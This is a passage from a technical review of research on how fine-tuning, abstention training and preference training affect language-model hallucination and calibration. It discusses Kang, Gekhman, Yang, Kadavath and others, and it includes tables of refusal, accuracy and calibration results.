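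Stopping training early may not be reliable protection either. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies so that they could control which facts a model had already learned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for only three passes over the training data. When all the examples of one kind of fact, such as people's universities, were new to the model, its accuracy on the universities it had already learned fell by more than half. Even a few new facts did severe damage if the training data included no familiar facts of the same kind.

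Dang and colleagues trace the damage to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. After training on new facts, the person's name influenced the answer less and the surrounding wording influenced it more. That makes sense if the model had nothing to retrieve for the names in the new examples. Adding a few familiar facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to the name and much of the accuracy. They repeated their key experiments on three other models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

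### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, come closer to testing the habit. They propose that a model learns a "blind guess" for questions outside its knowledge. It can't fit the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but it can reduce its error by learning what those answers tend to look like. It then gives the same kind of answer to unfamiliar questions later.

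They first tested this with multiple-choice questions, training two copies of Llama 2 7B, another small open model. In the first copy's training set, the right answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. Both copies did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy's answers drifted towards an even spread over the four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

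A second experiment used trivia questions, and here they counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. They trained three models:

- One copied the correct answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Another copied correct answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar test questions, it increasingly said "I don't know".
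- The last saw just as many examples of "I don't know", but attached to questions at random. It abstained about equally often whether a question was familiar or not.

This is good evidence for the third premise, since the models differed only in the answers they copied. It also shows that the number of admissions in the training data matters less than whether they are given to the right questions, as Gao's argument would predict. The later version of Kang and colleagues' paper repeats the result on Mistral 7B. They acknowledge that their account covers questions a model knows nothing about, but that many real questions are partly familiar.

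### Does the training also supply the missing fact?

One reader of Goldberg's note objected that Schulman's picture assumes the knowledge graph stays fixed. If fine-tuning changes all of the model's parameters, it could store "Solo" in the graph while teaching the model to say "Solo". The model would then be learning a fact, much as it does in pre-training, and its answer would not be dishonest.

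The objection does apply to Kang and colleagues, who used LoRA, which saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters instead of the original ones. But Dang and colleagues changed all the parameters and still found the damage. In the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues, the model eventually learned every new fact, and its other answers got worse at that point. So a model that trains on Tennby's birthday for long enough will learn it, but may forget facts about other botanists, and will be no better prepared for questions about botanists it hasn't been trained on.

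Fine-tuning is also a slow way to fill gaps. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes InstructGPT's post-training as mostly "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since post-training used less than 2% as much computing and data as pre-training.

### The InstructGPT result

Those same models supply the best-known evidence against Schulman and Goldberg. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained some versions of GPT-3 by imitation on about 13,000 prompts, and others by RLHF. Contractors then marked replies that contained made-up information. OpenAI's blog post gives rates of 41.4% for the original GPT-3, 7.8% after imitation and 17.2% after RLHF. (The paper gives 21% for the RLHF models.) If copying answers teaches models to invent, imitation shouldn't have cut the rate by four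 fifths, and the rate after RLHF shouldn't have been higher than after imitation.

The type of task explains much of this. Ouyang and colleagues counted made-up information only in "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarising a supplied article, where the reply should use only information from the prompt. The demonstrator and the model can both see the article, so the knowledge gap that Gao's argument depends on hardly arises. Goldberg says that the case for reinforcement learning applies to questions the model must answer from memory, and that imitation works very well when the answer is in a supplied text. The result is therefore compatible with the claim that imitation teaches a model to invent facts it doesn't know, such as a person's birthday.

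The result still counts against the view that feedback stops models from inventing answers in general. One likely contributor is that Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. The imitation-trained models also made 16 passes through the demonstrations, whereas the RLHF models started from separate copies that had made only two, with some pre-training text mixed in. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of adding RLHF to a given model.

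The figures also pool three sizes of model. Another reader of Goldberg's note cited the breakdown by size in the paper's appendix and replied that imitation did better only for the largest model, and only slightly. That is hard to reconcile with a pooled rate less than half as high, so the breakdown is a weak reason to dismiss the result.

A different test in the same paper favours RLHF. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. The table shows the share of replies that were true and, in brackets, the share that were both true and informative:

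| Parameters | Imitation | RLHF | RLHF with pre-training text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 32.4% (26.7%) | 54.6% (52.4%) | 29.7% (28.5%) |
| 6 billion | 43.6% (25.3%) | 58.6% (57.4%) | 47.6% (46.4%) |
| 175 billion | 51.5% (27.1%) | 75.5% (75.2%) | 71.2% (68.9%) |

RLHF produced more true replies than imitation in every comparison except one, at the smallest model size. Nearly half of the true replies from the largest imitation-trained model told the user nothing useful, while almost all of those from the RLHF models were useful. But a model can fail TruthfulQA by repeating a popular myth, which is different from making up an answer it doesn't know, so the test doesn't settle the question about birthdays either.

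The RLHF models could still make things up. When Ouyang and colleagues asked the largest one why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was no clear answer, then added that "some experts" believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state.

### Are scores the only cure?

The fourth premise is the weakest. Kang and colleagues' second trivia model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions by imitation alone. Gekhman and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the answers to the unknown facts, which made up half of their training set, with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, whereas a model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, and right answers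 from 43% to about 36%. Further training no longer lowered accuracy on the questions the model answered.

Both experiments also undercut the second premise, because they depended on finding out what the model knew before writing the demonstrations. A trainer can't observe a model's knowledge directly, but can estimate it by asking the same question many times. This takes a lot of computation, and Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million attempts to grade their whole dataset. Still, the problem that Schulman and Goldberg describe applies to demonstrations written without regard to what the model knows, and trainers can fit demonstrations to the model instead.

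Scoring a model's answers does not automatically stop it from bluffing either. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. In one version, the model also lost 3 points for abstaining. A blind guess among four options then had an expected score of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75, which is better than −3, and the model learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. In the other version, abstaining scored 0, so answering had a higher expected score only when the chance of being right was above 60%, and the model learned to abstain. Even that success relied on some imitation, because the researchers started from models that they had already trained by imitation to abstain on 40% of trivia questions and 50% of multiple-choice ones.

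Checking every fact in thousands of longer answers, such as biographies, is slow, so trainers often use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the score. The reward model can, in effect, learn to bluff too. If its training data includes high scores for claims that it has no means of checking, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, whether or not they are true.

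Kang and colleagues showed this by training one reward model on answers written by GPT-3.5, a stronger system, and another on answers from the same base model that the reward model was built on. Claims that were unfamiliar to the second reward model were mostly unfamiliar to the writer too, and so mostly wrong, which taught it to score unfamiliar claims low. They then used each to train a model that wrote biographies and plot summaries:

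| Training | True facts in biographies | True facts in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 53% | 54% |
| Then reinforcement learning, reward model trained on the base model's answers | 64% | 80% |

Reinforcement learning helped in both cases, as Schulman would expect, but most of the gain depended on matching the reward model's training data to what it knew. The answers improved mainly because they left out false details without losing true ones. For *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, the imitation-trained model described a small, yellow, furry dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model with the better-matched reward wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets. The show did feature puppets, but it was not a series of films.

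Schulman and Gao both claim less for reinforcement learning than the fourth premise does. According to The Decoder, Schulman thinks that imitation can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that reinforcement learning is needed to teach it when to do so. Schulman also warned that OpenAI's reward model at the time only predicted which of two answers people would prefer, so it couldn't measure how much worse a false answer was, and that the people ranking answers sometimes lacked the information to check a claim. Gao argues that reward favours calibration because overconfidence loses points, but expects models to exploit flaws in whatever reward the trainer writes down. Gao suggests a penalty that is small when training changes a model's confidence and large when it changes anything else.

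Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that uses no scores. The model acts first, the expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position, and training makes the expert's choice more probable. They argue that no number of recorded demonstrations can replace this, because demonstrations don't include the expert's responses to the model's own moves. The method should stop a model from treating its guess of 2 June as evidence about Tennby. Like any correction, though, it teaches the model to abstain only if the expert is willing to answer "I don't know" on the model's behalf.

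## Building demonstrations that match what the model knows

An expert has to find out what the model knows before writing "I don't know" on its behalf. The training text isn't enough to determine this. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) point out that models don't memorise everything they are trained on, and that rephrasing a question can make a model fail where it would otherwise succeed. They therefore count a model as knowing the answer to a question if it can give that answer correctly. Even then, the model can learn to abstain on the right questions only if its internal state differs between the questions it can answer and those it can't.

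### Signals of knowledge inside the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The model then learned to predict the label from the question alone. They called the predicted probability of "I know" P(IK).

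The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions that the largest model could usually answer from those it couldn't, measured by AUROC:

| Task | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

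The signal transferred unevenly to unfamiliar tasks, and calibration on them was often poor. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low probabilities to all story completions, including those it got right.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training had used only questions without added text.

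A model could do well on all this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of the same size trained on different text. On questions that only model A could answer, A's average P(IK) was 0.463, against 0.408 on questions that only model B could answer. B averaged 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. So P(IK) partly reflects what the particular model knows, but the difference is only about six percentage points.

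In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside Google's small Gemma 2 models for a signal of whether the model knows a name. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, whether the names belonged to basketball players, films, cities or songs. A known-name feature responded to "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

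These features affect the model's answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smallest chat model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused nearly every question. When they changed the model so it could no longer activate the feature, refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The features came from the base model, before any post-training, which suggests that fine-tuning connects "I don't know" to a signal that already exists. If so, a trainer may not need many demonstrations.

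Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, one circuit causes the model to say that it lacks information, and features for well-known names suppress that circuit. The model answers questions about Michael Jordan but declines to answer about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

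The signal therefore seems to reflect familiarity with a name more than knowledge of a particular fact. If Tennby's name appeared in dozens of plant catalogues and his birthday in one local history, a model might recognise him and invent the date. To find out whether the model knows a fact, a trainer therefore has to ask for that fact. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a forum post, describes a related case in which the model confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and steering with the name features works on that false belief too.

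### From ten samples to a training example

Yang and colleagues' simplest procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect questions with reference answers. They drew 8,000 from TriviaQA, a large set of general-knowledge questions, starting from an equal mix of ones the model got right and wrong.
2. Have the model answer each question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
3. Compare the answers with the reference and calculate the share that are right.
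4. Choose a threshold, τ. Label the question "known" if the share is at least τ, and "unknown" otherwise.
5. For a known question, use one of the model's own right answers as the target. For an unknown one, use a reply that admits ignorance.
6. Fine-tune the model on these targets by ordinary imitation.

Suppose the question is which university Tennby attended, and the model says "Oslo", the right answer, in 3 of its 10 samples. The label depends entirely on the threshold:

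| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Known | Unknown |
| Target reply | "Oslo" | "I don't know" |
| Cost of a wrong answer that would justify this threshold | 1/9 of a point | 1 point |
| Expected score for answering at that cost | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1/9 = 0.22 | 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 |

The bottom rows use the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, with its threshold t equal to τ. Choosing τ is like choosing t, except that the demonstrations fix the choice and no prompt can change it afterwards. Yang and colleagues set τ to 0.1, which favours answering, and found that higher values made the model more reliable but more prone to over-refusal.

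Ten samples give only a rough estimate. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly will get four or fewer right out of ten about 38% of the time, and the question will then be labeled "unknown" at τ = 0.5. Lucky guesses can also get a question labeled "known". If the model guesses Tennby's birthday at random, at least one of its ten dates will be right about 3% of the time, which is enough for "known" at τ = 0.1. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing will produce that label 94% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with a more extreme example, in which a model that picks a random number from 1 to 100 will name a composite number about three times in four, and so appear to know something.

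The reference answer may be wrong as well. One of Yang and colleagues' test questions asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark. The reference answer is yes, but Yang and colleagues found no conclusive evidence either way. A model that sensibly doubts the story would count as not knowing the answer.

### What targeted demonstrations achieve

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, use a simpler test, asking each question only once. The training target is always the reference answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model's answer matched it and "I am unsure" if it didn't. The model is therefore still trained to state facts it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found this harmful over many passes through the data, but Zhang and colleagues made only one.

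Average precision is high when right answers receive more confidence than wrong ones. On fill-in-the-blank questions from subjects absent from the training data, R-Tuning raised the average precision of LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, to 77.3, compared with 64.1 after ordinary imitation. But it lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter version from 78.1 to 74.6. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the larger model refused 96% to 98% of the time, against 2% to 12% after ordinary imitation. These refusal rates are limited evidence of success, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

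A variant called R-Tuning-U ignores the reference answer when it assigns the labels. It samples ten answers to each question and labels as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers vary most. This would catch the lucky guess about Tennby, since the other nine dates would differ from it, but not a misconception that the model repeats every time. R-Tuning-U usually beat the original on the fill-in-the-blank questions, but did worse on the multiple-choice ones with the largest model.

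Yang and colleagues report over-refusal directly, which makes their results more informative. They trained Llama 2 Chat 13B in several ways and tested it on new TriviaQA questions:

| Method | Abstained when it couldn't answer | Abstained on questions it originally got right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Instruction in the prompt, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
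| Imitation of reference answers on unknown questions | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| "I don't know" below τ = 0.1 | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Same, with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| All ten samples as separate examples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The version that states confidence in words puts a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" before each known answer, chosen to match the share of sampled answers that were correct. It did especially well on 1,000 questions about who wrote scientific papers published in 2023, which the model could not have known. It abstained on 80% of them, compared with 34% for the plain threshold method. Yang and colleagues didn't check whether the phrases were calibrated, so the result shows better abstention but not that "fairly confident" corresponds to a particular accuracy.

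The last method in the table turns each sample into its own example. For Tennby's university, three examples would say "Oslo" and seven "I don't know". A model that imitated them perfectly would abstain with 70% probability. Because the tests used the model's most probable wording, the method behaves roughly like a threshold of 0.5, which probably explains part of its extra caution.

Abstention training had little effect on other tasks. GPT-4 rated the original model's replies to requests such as summaries and creative writing at 8.62 out of 10, and those of the last two versions at 8.61 and 8.56. Large developers also use demonstrations of ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2 report, which says that examples encouraging refusal improved factual accuracy, and note that Meta has documented fine-tuning for this purpose in Llama 3.1.

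A trainer can also leave a model's answers unchanged and teach the model to grade them. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, collected answers from a model, marked each one right or wrong, and fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the mark. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, and worked almost as well as 20,000. On open-ended exam questions, their weakest fine-tuned model separated right answers from wrong ones better than any stronger model they had only prompted for its confidence. Penalizing the fine-tuned model for drifting from the original model's predictions cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%.

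This method produces a confidence score, so a program still has to apply a threshold to decide when to tell the user "I don't know". Kapoor and colleagues also showed the scores to people who were answering exam questions with a model's help. The participants followed the model more often when a trained score was high, and paid little attention to random scores. The scores helped the weakest participants most and did less for average accuracy.

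Mistral 7B, another small open model, was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting whether Llama 2 7B's answers were right. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that these scores probably aren't specific to a model. This is compatible with the small model-specific effect that Kadavath and colleagues found, because their experiments measured confidence before an answer existed. Judging a finished answer depends more on knowledge of the subject, and another model may have more of it.

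*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) extends the procedure to models that can look things up. It places retrieved documents in the training prompts and labels each question according to whether the model can answer it with those documents. The right target for Tennby's birthday is "14 March" if the local history is in the prompt and "I don't know" if the search finds only plant catalogues. As the rodeo example suggests, what a model can answer depends on what is in its prompt, so labels made without the documents would teach such a system to refuse too often.

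### Refusing too much on new questions

Zhang and colleagues describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that transfers between tasks. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, found that it can transfer far too readily. They trained Llama 3 8B on fill-in-the-blank questions from a set called ParaRel, using R-Tuning and a related method, SE-Tuning, which labels questions by how much the sampled answers differ in meaning. They counted "unsure" as abstaining. The table gives the share of all questions that each model answered correctly:

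| Test questions | Original | R-Tuning | SE-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 48.8% | 40.5% | 45.9% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% | 26.3% | 24.0% |
| Google search questions | 37.1% | 10.8% | 9.4% |
| Science exam questions | 65.3% | 14.6% | 9.2% |

New mistakes could account for some of the lost accuracy, but most of it came from over-refusal. An and Xu's other scores imply that on TriviaQA the R-Tuning model abstained on about half of the questions the original model had answered correctly and nearly three quarters of those it had got wrong. The loss of accuracy on ParaRel was modest, so a trainer who tested only on that dataset might have released the model.

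An and Xu were comparing these methods with their own reinforcement-learning method, which they may have tuned more carefully. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), which also favours reinforcement learning, reports that honesty training by imitation often generalises poorly. Yang and colleagues got better results on a different set of factual questions, where their models abstained on 10% to 24% of those they had originally got right. Training on general-knowledge questions, which vary much more than ParaRel's, probably helped. Average precision, the measure Zhang and colleagues relied on, can't reveal whether a model withholds too many answers, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked.

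### Learning the topic or the wording

Demonstrations can teach a model to abstain for the wrong reason. If nearly all the unknown questions in the training set are about botanists, the model can fit its targets by refusing every question about a botanist. It would then refuse to give Linnaeus's birthday while still inventing one for an obscure chemist. The model would still score well on a test set with the same mix of topics.

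Kapoor and colleagues checked their graded answers for such a shortcut. They kept each question and its right-or-wrong mark but replaced the model's answer with an incorrect one, so that only the question could help predict the mark. A model trained on this altered data did surprisingly well, though clearly worse than one trained on the real answers. This suggests that topic explains a good part, but not all, of what these models learn.

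The form of a question can mislead a model too. After training on open questions, Yang and colleagues' most cautious model abstained on only 9.5% of the multiple-choice questions it couldn't answer. Adding 284 multiple-choice examples to the original 8,000 examples raised the rate to 79%. But the model also refused 45% of the multiple-choice questions it had originally got right, and its accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. It had learned to abstain on multiple-choice questions without learning which ones it should abstain on. Asking a model about the same facts in several formats, and mixing easy and obscure questions within each topic, can expose both problems.

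### Labels that no longer fit the model

The labels describe the model as it was before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes it. Training on the answer "Oslo" may teach the model a university it only half knew, while other examples may damage its recall of facts it used to know. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested how well 12 kinds of confidence score ranked good outputs above bad ones after six models were fine-tuned for translation, question answering and maths. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104, and which would happen could not be predicted from the original model. In the worst case, one further pass through the data lowered the ranking score by 0.29, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

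Some of that study's scores measured agreement between samples, the signal R-Tuning-U uses for its labels, though the study did not train models to abstain. To find stale labels, a trainer can repeat the ten-sample test on the fine-tuned model, requiring an answer each time. The model may now answer some "unknown" questions correctly and some "known" questions incorrectly. Relabelling fixes this, but each round would take another 80,000 answers for Yang and colleagues' training set. Kapoor and colleagues expect the difficulty to grow if one model learns to answer and to judge its answers at the same time, because the correct judgements would keep changing during training.

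Labels based on one model's knowledge can be wrong for another. Suppose a large model can correctly give the birthdays of 70 out of 100 botanists, and a smaller model can give only 40 of those 70. If the smaller model is trained on the larger one's labels, it will abstain on the most obscure botanists but make up birthdays for the 30 moderately obscure ones that only the larger model can answer. Labels from a weaker model would instead cause over-refusal. Yang and colleagues avoid both problems by building a new training set for each model.

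Similar models may be able to share labels with little harm. Kadavath and colleagues trained two equal-sized models, A and B, to predict both their own successes and each other's. Both models predicted A's successes equally well, with an AUROC of 0.863. B predicted its own successes with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.846 for A's predictions of B. However, the two models got many of the same questions right, which would not be true of a small model and a much larger one.

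### Is this still imitation?

These methods fine-tune the model by ordinary imitation, but they borrow from feedback training. The trainer scores the model's own answers to choose each target reply. Yang and colleagues define a value function that equals 1 when the model correctly answers a known question or abstains on an unknown one, and 0 otherwise. A trainer could use the same function as a reward in reinforcement learning.

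The methods also differ in whose answers the model copies. For questions the model can answer, Yang and colleagues use its own correct answers, so the admissions of ignorance are the only text it didn't write. R-Tuning uses reference answers throughout, which makes it closer to ordinary imitation.

Their results support a weaker version of Schulman's claim. A trainer does need to score the model's own answers, but can use those scores without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has the advantage of scoring new answers throughout training, so its scores stay more up to date as the model changes.

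## Training on human preferences and what it does to calibration

Preference training also scores new answers as the model changes, but the scores come from people's choices, and people sometimes choose a wrong answer. Its standard form, RLHF, has three steps:

1. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The trainer fits a reward model to many such choices. This is usually a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number, R, instead of text.
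3. The language model writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes the high-scoring replies more probable.

The second step minimises

−log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)),

where x is the prompt, y₁ is the reply the person chose and y₂ is the one they rejected. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a predicted chance that people will choose y₁. Nothing in the formula refers to truth. A rater who hasn't seen the local history may prefer "Ivar Tennby was born on 2 June" to "I don't know when he was born" because it answers the question, and the reward model will learn to score such replies highly.

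Overconfidence can come from the raters, if they prefer confident replies. It can also come from the optimisation, which can turn a mild preference into near-certainty.

### Do raters dislike hedging?

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted hedges, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", and expressions of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", in four datasets used to train an open reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so raters didn't favour extra certainty. The reward model penalised hedges heavily. Given only the opening words of a reply, it gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to expressions of certainty and −1.86 to hedges.

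A preference for plain statements can be enough to mislead users, because people take an answer like "It's 2 June" as confident even without a phrase that expresses certainty. In a trivia game with an imaginary AI agent, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers that began with phrases like "I'm certain it's". When the agent hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

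The raters may have had good reason to reject hedged replies. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chat models, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of those that expressed certainty. If the rated replies followed the same pattern, even a rater who looked only for errors would have rejected more of the hedged ones. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters marked fewer errors in more assertive replies, but it acknowledges that good replies may simply come across as more assertive.

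When an AI model does the rating, the bias can instead favor hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of replies about images, rated by OpenAI's GPT-4V. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred replies contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A model trained on these ratings might hedge more, but it wouldn't be better calibrated unless it hedged on the questions it was more likely to get wrong.

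### From a mild preference to near-certainty

During the third step, trainers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty and π₀ gives the starting model's probabilities, the ideal result is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β).

DPO aims for the same result without a separate reward model.

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to say that Tennby studied at Oslo or at Bergen, and 70% of raters prefer the reply that says Oslo. The reward model fits their choices with a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With β = 1, the trained model says "Oslo" 70% of the time. With β = 0.1 and the same ratings, the score difference multiplies the odds of "Oslo" by about 4,800, and the model says it 99.98% of the time. Even the 70% is the share of raters who preferred the answer, which may differ from the probability that it is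 correct.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this excess "preference collapse". They argue that it also affects multiple-choice questions, where preference-trained models put most of their probability on one letter whether or not it is correct.

Training by prediction tends to correct excessive probabilities because lowering them improves the model's predictions, as Kalai and colleagues argue. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to the meaning of whole answers, whatever their wording, and prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would improve its predictions. They assume that pre-training finds these adjustments, and their experiments support this. The argument doesn't cover training on rewards, where lowering excessive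 confidence need not raise the score, but it doesn't rule out good calibration there either.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known early evidence that training on human preferences can damage calibration. Xiao and colleagues credit it with the observation that a well-calibrated model became poorly calibrated after RLHF, although Kadavath and colleagues had reported poor calibration in an RLHF model in 2022. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4's data and training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from preferences. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the report as evidence that calibration is damaged by both RLHF and instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies to instructions. It attributes the damage to developers optimising what they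 measure, which usually doesn't include calibration.

More recent open models show the same decline. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They compared each base model with its post-trained version, both with and without the usual chat formatting. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) of the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters:

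| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by about five percentage points on average. The chat format explains only a small part of the damage to calibration, but the test treats post-training as a single step, so it can't separate the effects of imitation from those of preference training. It also excludes closed models, because their developers don't usually release a base version for comparison.

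Zhou and colleagues did separate the training stages, but they measured how the models worded their answers. The base and imitation-trained versions of GPT-3 hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often than it hedged. These counts alone don't show whether the certainty was justified.

### Repairing probabilities with one number

If preference training exaggerates all of a model's probabilities in much the same way, a trainer may be able to reverse the effect with temperature scaling. This method raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature T above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 exaggerates the differences.

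Suppose a preference-trained model is 90% confident that Tennby studied at Oslo. With T = 2.5, each probability is raised to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4. This turns 0.90 into 0.959, and doing the same for the other three universities gives 0.325, 0.246 and 0.158. The four results add up to 1.688, so the new probability for Oslo is 0.959/1.688, or 0.57.

| University | Before scaling | After scaling with T = 2.5 |
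|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Bergen | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Uppsala | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Copenhagen | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The trainer chooses T by trying different values on questions with known answers. Here, 2.5 would be a good choice if the model was right on about 57% of the questions it answered with 90% confidence.

Kadavath and colleagues found that the same temperature, 2.5, largely repaired their RLHF model's calibration on three different evaluations. The formula for the ideal result of preference training suggests why a single temperature can work so well. If rewards rise in proportion to the logarithm of the starting model's probabilities, training raises those probabilities to a power, and the right temperature reverses this exactly. But rewards can also favour answers for reasons unrelated to the starting model's confidence, such as agreement with a popular misconception, and no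 temperature can undo that. Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature couldn't repair.

A single temperature also can't suit every subject if the model is overconfident about botanists but accurate about football. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the answers either, so the model will still most likely reply "Oslo" unless a program acts on the corrected 57%.

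### Did imitation do the damage?

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the loss of calibration to imitation training, the stage before RLHF. They trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model, on example replies and then applied RLHF. Training on the examples generally made calibration worse, and more passes through them made it worse still. Calibration was worst after training on Alpaca, a set of replies that an OpenAI model had generated. Conversations written by volunteers did less damage, perhaps because they were more varied. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca-trained model caused no significant further decline, even after three passes.

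This counterexample is useful but narrow. Zhu and colleagues ran RLHF on only one model, and training on Alpaca had already harmed its calibration. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the replies. For the RLHF stage, the researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and they had found in their imitation experiments that LoRA limits damage to calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues got a different result with three versions of Mistral 7B. They asked each question 50 times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The base and imitation-trained versions were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. Xie and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, also favour imitation.

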